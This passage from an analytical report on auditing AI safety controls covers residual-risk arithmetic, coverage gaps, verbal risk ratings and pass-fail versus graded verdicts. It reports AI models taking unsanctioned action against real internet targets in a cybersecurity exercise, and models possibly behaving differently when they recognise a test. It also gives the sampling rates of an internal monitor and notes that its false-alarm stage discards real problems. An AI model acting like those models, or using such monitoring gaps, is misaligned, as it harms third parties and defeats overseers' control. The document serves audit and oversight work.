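The company would meet the deadline but still miss its goal for the year. To stay within 1.0, it would have to switch on the filter within about 120 days. If a quarter of the attempts blocked on other routes move to the contractor platform, the total is 3.7 a year before the new filter and 0.91 after it, and the company has less than 12 days to switch the filter on. An auditor who grants a conditional pass should calculate the deadline from the risk this way, or require the company to close the platform until the filter is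 running.

**Management-system certification.** The company set a risk limit of 1.0 and is operating a product at 1.6. An auditor would probably call this a major nonconformity, because keeping risk within the limit is one of the management system's intended results. The certification body would have to verify the correction before issuing a certificate. The company could get one sooner by leaving the contractor platform out of the scope, but contractors could then learn nothing from the certificate about the platform they use.

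**Qualified opinion.** The auditor has to decide whether the gap is pervasive, which depends on how the gap is measured. The contractor platform is one of three routes and accounts for 10% of the inherent risk, but about 63% of the residual risk (1.0 of 1.6). If the company claims that its filter covers its products, a qualified opinion that names the exception would be fair. If it claims that the assistant stays within 1.0 expected incidents a year, the claim as a whole is false, and the opinion should be adverse.

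The auditor should judge a **compensating control** against the requirement it replaces. Suppose the scheme requires a filter that stops 90% of harmful attempts on every route, but the contractor platform's old software can't run one. The company proposes that its staff review contractors' requests instead, and tests show that they stop 60% of harmful attempts. That would bring the total down to exactly 1.0 if nobody moved between routes, so it might satisfy the safety goal. The auditor should still refuse it as a compensating control, because it stops less than the required 90%. If the company instead limited contractors to a fixed list of approved tasks, and skilled testers found that this stopped at least 90% of harmful attempts, the auditor could give it full credit, provided that no other requirement already required such a list.

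## Reporting what is reduced and what is left

Most people who rely on an audit verdict never see how it was reached. If the example company announces that its assistant has passed, a buyer can't tell how much of the credit comes from tests and how much from guesses. To check the credit, the buyer needs to know which routes each control covers, how much it stops on them, and how uncertain that figure is. The company should also name anything untested and report the residual risk next to the pass line.

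### The example assistant after the fix

Suppose the company has now switched on the 90% filter for its contractor platform. The company's testers give a best estimate of what each filter misses and a pessimistic figure that the evidence doesn't rule out.

| Route | Expected incidents a year without controls | Filter misses, best estimate | Filter misses, pessimistic | Incidents left, best estimate | Incidents left, pessimistic |
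|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | 6 | 5% | 8% | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Developer interface | 3 | 10% | 15% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Contractor platform | 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 10 | | | 0.70 | 1.13 |

The assistant meets the goal of "at most 1.0 expected incidents a year" by a margin of 0.3 on the best estimates, but fails it on the pessimistic ones. The goal doesn't specify which total to use.

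Adding up three pessimistic figures may be too harsh, because all three filters are unlikely to be at their worst together if the errors in the estimates are independent. A common approximation squares the gaps between the two columns, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(0.18² + 0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.25

The pessimistic total is then about 0.95, and the assistant passes again. But if the same AI grader marked every test and overlooked some successful attacks, all three filters would look better than they are. In that case 1.13 is the safer figure.

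The table also assumes that nobody moves between routes. If a quarter of blocked attempts move to the contractor platform, the best estimate rises to 0.91 and the pessimistic total to 1.53. The figure of 10 incidents a year without controls is another assumption, because the company has never run the assistant unfiltered. If the true figure were 15, in the same proportions, the best estimate would be 1.05, and the assistant would fail even if its filters worked as tested.

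The company can defend either column if it chose before seeing the results. The best estimate suits harms that happen often enough for staff to notice a mistake and correct it. The pessimistic total is better for harms that nobody can undo, and it also gives the company a reason to test more. If a larger test showed that the public chat's filter misses at most 5.5%, the total would drop from 1.13 to 0.98 without any change to the filter.

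### Eleven months without a biological-weapons filter

A coverage table helps only if it lists every route. Anthropic found in 2026 that it had left one out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, broadly assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. It rated the risk that people with limited resources would use the models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The controls it listed included classifiers, which are AI filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive, and manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers.

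Six months later, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the filters had not covered any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, and the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

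The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged. Nothing reached a reviewer, so for eleven months Anthropic's staff could not tell whether the filters had stopped working or there was no misuse to flag.

Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse of a worrying kind, although a handful of conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short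 and it reasoned that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated interaction.

This is reasonable evidence that nothing terrible happened, but Anthropic had acknowledged that an attacker could have taken a red-teaming job and used it as an excuse to ask dangerous questions. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378, finding no misuse in them can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that as many as 34 of the 378 were misuse passed off as testing. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

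Anthropic also corrected its rating of the risk at the time of the February report from very low to low. It wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

That inference is sound, and it explains why a rating can get worse after a company closes a gap and finds no harm. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company keeps poor track of its routes. Such a company has a 50% chance of a serious gap, while a careful one has a 5% chance. Before any discovery, the assessor puts the chance of a gap at 14%. After the company finds one, it probably keeps poor track of its routes, and the chance of a further gap of the same kind rises to about 37%.

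Anthropic had a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, it confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without filters to block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

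### Showing that a control was running

The February report described controls that existed and worked where they ran. To support a claim about coverage, a company also needs evidence that each control was running on each route. The example company could test every route daily with a few harmless requests that its filter should block, and publish the results. If the filter blocks 95% of such requests and the requests differ enough to count as independent, a working filter would miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 times, so staff would discover a missing filter within a day or so.

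If a control checks only a sample of traffic, the report should give the sampling rate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary, lists the rates Anthropic disclosed for one of the systems that monitor its models' work inside the company. That system checks 25% of potentially consequential actions from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. It would take three harmful actions at the 25% rate, or about 350 at the 0.2% rate, for the monitor to have a better-than-even chance of examining at least one.

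A problematic action can escape notice even after it is examined. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the same report, the AI blogger Zvi points to a later stage that filters out false alarms before people look at the results. This stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the real problems. A report that gave only the first stage's detection rate would overstate the protection.

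Reports of safety tests should also say exactly what was tested. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update*, an assessment of Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Three days later, it amended the report to clarify that red-teamers had tested only one key component of the company's monitoring system. Readers of the first version could easily have assumed that the result covered the untested components too.

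### Probability, harm and the unmitigated fraction

Anthropic's August report also breaks down misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions or basic ethics and contributes to a catastrophe. As Zvi describes it, Anthropic divides the risk into kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

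This is the example assistant's formula with the inherent risk split into probability and harm. Keeping the factors separate shows which ones each piece of evidence can change. Better monitoring, for instance, lowers the unmitigated fraction but leaves the model as misaligned as before.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Do controls prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
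| Unknown and severe, in many situations | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations only | Low expected harm, with less confidence (one rating for both factors) | | Likely |

Readers can't calculate the remaining risk from probabilities given only in words. If a report says that severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" and that controls are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm, those phrases could reasonably mean 1% and 60%, or 5% and 50%. The chance that misalignment occurs and the controls fail to prevent the harm is 0.4% on the first reading and 2.5% on the second, about six times as high.

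The factors also depend on each other. Zvi objects to the "somewhat likely" in the table because misalignment that is widespread and still unknown must already have escaped detection. Controls that rely on detecting it therefore deserve less credit in that case than on average. This is another shared failure, because the same failure to detect misalignment makes the probability estimate wrong and the control ineffective.

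The overall risk can't be smaller than any one of its parts. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so, as Zvi points out, the overall risk must be at least "low". Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

Anthropic still raised the rating to "low". Its September 2026 *System Card* for the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The most prominent was a July exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Raising the rating was a sensible precaution, but a single word had to convey both the estimate and the uncertainty about it. With a range, Anthropic could have shown that its best estimate had not changed while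 the upper end had risen.

### When the argument fails but the conclusion holds

In the first half of 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk assessments of Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

In March, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about how much the alignment tests could detect, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that they might have missed more.

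The May review covered Anthropic's claim that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked in its argument that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it.

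METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic then planned changes to the section. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but they still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

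If METR had been allowed only one verdict, it would have had to either endorse a poor argument or imply a danger it didn't believe in. An auditor of the example assistant could face the same choice. Suppose the company bases its 5% figure for the public chat on a test in which 2 of 40 attacks succeeded. The auditor might find that test too small, run 400 attacks and see 20 succeed. The company's figure was right even though its argument was inadequate. If the auditor reports both verdicts, the company learns that it should improve its testing, and buyers learn that the filter is no worse than claimed.

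A reviewer who gives a separate verdict on the result may rely on evidence that is easy to find but proves little. METR's confidence in March depended partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is weak evidence about rare harms. A system that averages 1.6 serious incidents a year has a 78% chance of going eight weeks without one, and a system that averages 0.7 has a 90% chance. METR also cited the lack of dramatic new demonstrations of what the model could do, which is stronger evidence because users would probably have noticed those sooner.

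Readers also need to know what a reviewer looked at. Neither review covered Anthropic's section on biological weapons, so METR's agreement offered no assurance about the rating that the company later corrected. For the March review, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders can't repeat this check, but a reviewer can tell them whether the hidden material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents used inside four companies, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. By contrast, Anthropic's August report lists ten controls against theft of its models, but the company redacted the caveats on six without identifying which six, so a careful reader has to give all ten less weight.

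### How readers interpret "very low"

Between February and August, Anthropic's four ratings converged on the same word for different reasons.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model causes or enables a catastrophe | Very low but not negligible | Low | More uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| AI automates research and development | Very low | Low | The clearest tests no longer register improvements |
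| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low but not negligible | Anthropic discovered the missing filter |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Nothing in the rating, although Anthropic reworded the threshold |

Zvi complains that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". An earlier attempt at a definition didn't help much. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic explained "very low but not negligible" as meaning that its models posed no "significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to later catastrophes.

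Experts have long disagreed about what such words mean without noticing. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". His colleagues had all agreed to the phrase, but when he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Words are especially poor at conveying small probabilities, and most catastrophic risks have small probabilities. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told some patients that a side effect was "rare", the official European term for its frequency, and gave others the actual figure of 0.04%. Patients who read the word estimated the chance at 18% on average, while those who saw the number estimated about 2%, which was still far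 too high.

Readers interpret a probability term more accurately when its numerical range is printed beside it than when the definition is elsewhere in the document. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people on the terms that US intelligence agencies use. With no definitions, 32% of their interpretations matched the official meaning. Printing the numerical range in brackets after each term raised this to 66%, but putting the definitions behind a link or a pop-up brought no substantial improvement. Official definitions also differ, with "very unlikely" meaning 5% to 20% to US intelligence agencies and 0% to 10% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

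When a company can't give a number, it can at least describe each level. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic rated its help with chemical and biological weapons on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave a median of 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. The written levels made visible a disagreement that an average would have hidden.

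### Why risk matrices misrank rare disasters

Many organisations rate risks on a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a score, and the score is often the two ratings multiplied together.

Suppose likelihood and severity are each rated from 1 to 5, and each step means a tenfold increase. A hazard with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 causes the same expected harm as one rated 3 on both, because it is 100 times rarer and 100 times worse. Yet multiplying the ratings gives the rare, severe hazard a score of 5 and the moderate one a score of 9. An organisation that addressed the highest scores first would leave potential catastrophes until late. Adding the ratings would correctly give both hazards the same score, 6, but only because every step is the same size.

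Wide bands also cause mistakes. If "unlikely" means up to 0.5 incidents a year and "moderate" means a cost of €1 million to €10 million, a hazard that causes 0.4 incidents a year at €9 million each is unlikely and moderate. A second hazard that causes 0.6 incidents a year at €2 million each falls in the next likelihood band and gets a worse colour, even though its expected cost is €1.2 million a year, a third of the first hazard's €3.6 million.

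Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these cases aren't rare. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, as is common in practice, a matrix can do worse than random ranking.

Defenders of risk matrices say they are quick, need little data and get engineers and managers talking about the same list. Those are fair reasons to use a matrix to decide which risks to estimate properly, but they don't justify using its colours to credit a control, because a cell doesn't show how much risk the control removed.

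### Whether numbers promise too much

The usual objection to numbers is false precision. A figure such as 0.70 looks like a measurement even if half of its inputs are guesses, and readers may remember it after they have forgotten the caveats.

Anthropic gave figures for one part of its assessment, the likelihood of a catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons. As Zvi reports them, each threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use within a decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten actors, the result matches the overall range Zvi quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

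The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the figures don't look precise, but they do give readers a specific estimate to dispute. Zvi thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low and asks how many actors there are, an objection he couldn't have made if the estimate had just been "low". The figures also show that a small probability can still mean a large expected harm. Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a novel weapon could be at least ten times as damaging. One in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, so with ten times the damage, the expected damage would be about twice as large.

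Evidence also suggests that forecasters' numbers contain information that words would lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to the ranges that common probability words cover, which made the forecasts consistently less accurate. But those forecasters answered questions that events soon settled, so they could learn from their mistakes. People who forecast AI catastrophes don't get that feedback, so the second digit of their estimates is probably worthless.

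A range is a good compromise. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* that giving a numerical range lowered readers' trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings about uncertainty lowered it more.

### A model report entry

This entry for the example assistant also states the assumption that a quarter of blocked attempts move to the contractor platform. It includes the 0.03 incidents a year that the company accepted for filter outages there.

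| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pass line | At most 1.0 expected serious incidents a year across all routes, judged on the best estimate. The company set this rule before testing. |
| Coverage | The filter runs on all three routes. Daily test requests confirm this. |
| Harmful attempts missed | Public chat 5% (pessimistic figure 8%), developer interface 10% (15%), contractor platform 10% (20%) |
| Not tested | Requests in languages other than English, and attacks on the contractor platform by skilled people who adapt |
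| Unmeasured assumptions | 10 incidents a year without controls, and a quarter of blocked attempts moving to the contractor platform |
| Accepted doubts | Filter outages on the contractor platform, 0.03 incidents a year |
| Residual risk | 0.94 incidents a year, or 1.56 if every filter performs at its pessimistic figure |
| Verdict on the result | Pass under the stated rule. The assistant would fail on the pessimistic total. |
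| Verdict on the argument | Adequate for the public chat and the developer interface in English, inadequate for the contractor platform |
| Withheld from the public version | The test requests. Nothing withheld would change either verdict. |
| Reasons to reassess | A missed daily test, a new route, or a rise in harmful requests on the contractor platform |

The two verdicts differ because the company hasn't yet had skilled testers attack the contractor platform's filter, even though a slightly weaker filter would turn the pass into a fail.

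Many readers will see only a headline, so the company could write: "Our filters cut expected serious incidents from an estimated 10 a year to about 0.9, against a limit of 1.0, but the actual number could be as high as 1.6, and we haven't yet tested the contractor platform against skilled attackers."

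## Whether pass-fail or graded verdicts work better

The example company's report gives buyers both a verdict (pass) and an estimate (0.94 expected serious incidents a year, against a limit of 1.0). Many schemes publish only one of the two. A company either releases a product or doesn't, so someone has to make a yes-or-no decision, and a scheme that publishes only a score leaves that decision to the reader. The questions are therefore whether the assessor should decide pass or fail, and whether outsiders should see the estimate behind that decision.

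### The case for a plain pass or fail

A regulator can ban the sale of products that fail. Acting on a score of 71% is much harder, because the regulator first has to argue that 71% is too low. If everyone knows the passing standard beforehand, the company can dispute only whether the evidence meets it.

A scale also gives the company more to bargain over. An assessor who has given a half-working control six points out of ten may find it hard to refuse a seventh, and enough small concessions can change the result. Under a pass-fail criterion such as "a filter runs on every route", a company with an unfiltered route gains nothing by arguing that the route is small.

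Pass-fail criteria also keep a high average from making up for a fatal gap. If the example company met 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria and missed only the one on filtering its contractor platform, it would score 95% but still fail under a rule that requires it to meet every criterion.

Finally, a fixed limit protects a company from its staff gradually justifying a weaker standard. If the limit is 1.0, staff close to a release date see 1.03 as nearly as good, and a year later they see 1.07 as nearly as good as 1.03.

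### The case for a graded estimate

With a graded estimate, a company can get credit for improving whether it passes or fails. Under a pass-fail verdict, the example company got no credit for its first filter because it still failed, and it would get none for cutting its expected incidents from 0.94 to 0.5 because it would already have passed. If buyers and insurers could see the estimate, the company might benefit financially from both improvements.

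Graded verdicts also direct effort to the largest remaining risk. A list of failed criteria can include both an unfiltered platform and an unsigned form without showing which matters more, while an estimate of the risk from each route shows which one to fix first.

The estimate also shows how close a pass was, which matters because audits are imprecise. Suppose a system's true risk is 0.94 and an audit's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25. An auditor would fail the system about 40% of the time, and two independent auditors would reach opposite verdicts nearly half the time. If they published estimates of 0.9 and 1.1 with their ranges, readers would see that the audits largely agreed.

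### Why certifiers hide detail

Certifiers often measure quality on a fine scale but publish only a pass. Economists have several explanations for this, and in some the public is better off with less detail.

One explanation is profit. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied certifiers that decide how much to reveal about sellers. In a class of markets, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. The reason can be seen in an invented market where products are worth anything from €0 to €100, evenly spread, and only the sellers know which are good.

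- If the certifier publishes exact values, only sellers of good products pay for a certificate. Its best fee is €25, which half the sellers pay, so it earns €12.50 per product on the market.
- If it certifies everything above a bare minimum, it can charge almost €50. Buyers will pay €50, the average value, for any certified product and nothing for an uncertified one, because they take a missing certificate as a sign of a worthless product. So every seller pays.

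The certifier earns about four times as much from the second policy, and buyers learn almost nothing. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that pass-fail tests are also likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. A planner acting for society could do better by raising the standard. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluations and decides which results to publish is in much the same position as those sellers, so widespread use of pass-fail results isn't evidence that buyers prefer them.

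But hiding detail can also leave the public better informed. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) showed in *Coarse Grades* that coarse grades encourage sellers of middling quality to apply for certification, and that the extra participation can outweigh the lost detail. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applying costs a seller the value of 40 points of quality.

| Scheme | Who applies | Public's average error about quality |
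|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Sellers above 80 | 16 points |
| Pass or fail, with the line at 50 | Sellers above 50 | 12.5 points |

A seller with a quality of 70 doesn't apply for an exact score, because 70 minus the 40-point cost of applying leaves 30, and buyers assume that an unscored product is worth 40 on average. The same seller does apply under pass-fail, because buyers assume that a product with a pass is worth 75. If applying costs only 10 points, every seller above 20 seeks an exact score, and the public's average error falls to 1 point. In this example, pass-fail is more informative only when applying costs more than about 35 points.

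The argument also depends on sellers being free not to seek certification. In an earlier version of their paper, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) contrasted two American appliance labels. Energy Star is voluntary and shows only that a product has passed, while EnergyGuide is compulsory and gives the exact figure. High-risk AI systems in the EU will have to go through conformity assessment, so hiding their scores wouldn't attract more applicants.

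Coarse grades can also increase effort when people care about rank. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) models students who want to finish ahead of each other. With exact marks, a strong student can coast and still beat a weaker one who works hard. With broad grades, the coasting student risks sharing a B with the hard worker, so both have more reason to work. In an earlier version of the paper, Dubey and Geanakoplos concluded that when abilities differ widely, the best scheme gives fewer As than there are top students. This could apply to AI developers that compete for a reputation for safety, but not to a company that only wants permission to sell.

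Companies stop improving at the pass mark when buyers can't see any improvement beyond it. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* (Albano and Lizzeri, 1997) models producers who choose the quality of their products, and finds that the amount of disclosure strongly affects that quality. Suppose the example company could prevent another 0.2 incidents a year for €100,000. If its certificate shows only "pass", buyers can't distinguish a system with 0.94 incidents a year from one with 0.74, so the company can't recover the money by charging more.

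### What happened in restaurants, schools and cars

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known test of public grading, and the evidence that they reduce illness has weakened. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade based on their inspection score. Jin and Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the result didn't hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. They also found an apparent effect when they applied the same method to neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

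Researchers found that restaurants were 35% more likely to score in the A range on an unannounced inspection in the three years after New York City introduced letter grades in 2010 than in the three years before. That may reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that a good score in New York hardly predicted a restaurant's later cleanliness, and that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. He found no clear health benefit in New York, although Firestone and Hedberg (2018) later reported that salmonella infections had fallen about 5% a year faster in the city than in the rest of the state. Grades can't direct effort well if the underlying scores are mostly noise or if every restaurant gets the same grade.

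There is clearer evidence that a pass line shifts effort towards cases near the line. A 2002 federal law imposed sanctions on American schools if too few pupils reached a proficiency standard. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared Chicago pupils with earlier pupils who had similar starting scores. Pupils in the middle of the range did better than their earlier counterparts, but the weakest did little or no better. A company that needs a certain number of routes to meet a pass line has the same reason to neglect its worst route.

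Car safety testing uses both pass-fail and graded verdicts. Every car sold in Europe must pass legal crash tests, and Euro NCAP, an independent testing programme, also awards stars to many models. When Euro NCAP began in 1997, it ran its frontal crash test at 64 km/h, compared with 56 km/h in the legal test. Carmakers objected that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo did so within months. A pass in the slower legal test could not have shown that this was possible.

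Star ratings also bear some relation to deaths. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) compared Euro NCAP ratings with injuries in crashes that Swedish police recorded. The risk of a fatal injury was 68% (±32 percentage points) lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Five-star cars also tended to be newer, so the tests can't account for the whole difference. Still, this is better evidence than there is for restaurant grades, probably because a crash test measures something close to the harm people want to avoid.

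### Defence contractors' own scores

American defence contractors receive an exact score under the 110-point system described earlier, but they often assess themselves. The clearest public comparisons between self-assessments and outside assessments come from fraud settlements. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

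In 2019, before contractors had to report scores, the defence department's inspector general audited contractors whose contracts already required them to follow the same security standard. The auditors also found gaps, including missing multi-factor login and weak passwords.

This evidence doesn't show how inaccurate a typical contractor's score is, because prosecutors pick serious cases and the inspector general's sample was small. But MORSECORP's score was off by 246 points on a scale from −203 to 110, which shows that a finely graded scale doesn't guarantee accuracy. A company can misreport a pass just as easily, so both kinds of verdict need an outside check.

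### Percentages without a pass line

AI developers have received graded scores too. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It rated each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (met to the highest possible standard), with five possible scores in between. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

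| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 7% or less | 12% | 7% | 8% |
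| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The scores are useful even without a pass line. Cohere's lowest, for example, was 5%, for analysing risks. A company can look up each provision it lacks and often find a rival that already has it. A framework that combined the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median, so the low scores aren't all due to impossible demands. The researchers can also repeat the scoring to track changes.

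But a reader can't tell whether 34% is acceptable. The benchmark comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers call it aspirational. They scored what companies had written, not whether the controls work or staff follow the rules. A company could therefore get a high score for defining a capability threshold that is far too lenient.

Companies with the same overall score can also differ in ways that matter for partial controls. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16%, but NVIDIA scored nearly three times as high on risk treatment, the category that covers safeguards. The ranking also depends on the weights. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, but doubling the weight of risk treatment would have reversed their order. Another index, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also considered what companies do outside their frameworks.

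Small gaps in the ranking mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so three such changes could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### How far legal experts agree on a five-point scale

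A graded verdict is only useful if different assessors give similar grades. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested this for the EU's AI Act. They used an AI model to write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam proctoring. Each extract concerned one article of the Act. Three people from a team of six with legal training then rated each extract from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high).

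The scorers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two scorers, one who tended to score low and one who tended to score high. Without them, alpha rose to 0.786. An audit body could reduce such disagreement by having all its assessors score the same few cases and correcting for those who are consistently harsh or lenient.

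Other disagreements were about the substance. The widest split was over a credit-scoring system's score for Article 9, which requires "acceptable" residual risk without defining it. One expert gave the system 1 and the other two gave it 5. If a score of 4 or more counted as a pass, the system would pass on the median (5) but fail on the average (3.7).

Where the pass line is set would matter even more. Of the 360 ratings, 31% were a 5, 43% were at least a 4 and 61% were at least a 3. Moving the line from 5 to 3 would nearly double the share of passing ratings without any change in the ratings themselves.

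The study doesn't show that pass-fail verdicts would have been more consistent, because none of the experts gave one. Merging their scores into two groups would hide a disagreement between 1 and 2 but turn a disagreement between 3 and 4 into opposite verdicts. The experts also saw only short extracts, whereas a real auditor could ask questions and run tests.

AI models came close to the experts' median scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 extracts. But o3 mini, an OpenAI model, scored higher than the median on 54% of them and lower on only 2%, so a company that could choose its AI assessor would have reason to choose o3 mini.

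### When the pass line moves

A fixed line gives protection only while it stays fixed. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed the capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. The system card for its Claude Opus 4.8 model prints the two versions side by side:

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
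|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" threat actors make or obtain such weapons and use them | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a team could do the whole job without a world-leading specialist |
| Who it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
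| Scale of harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

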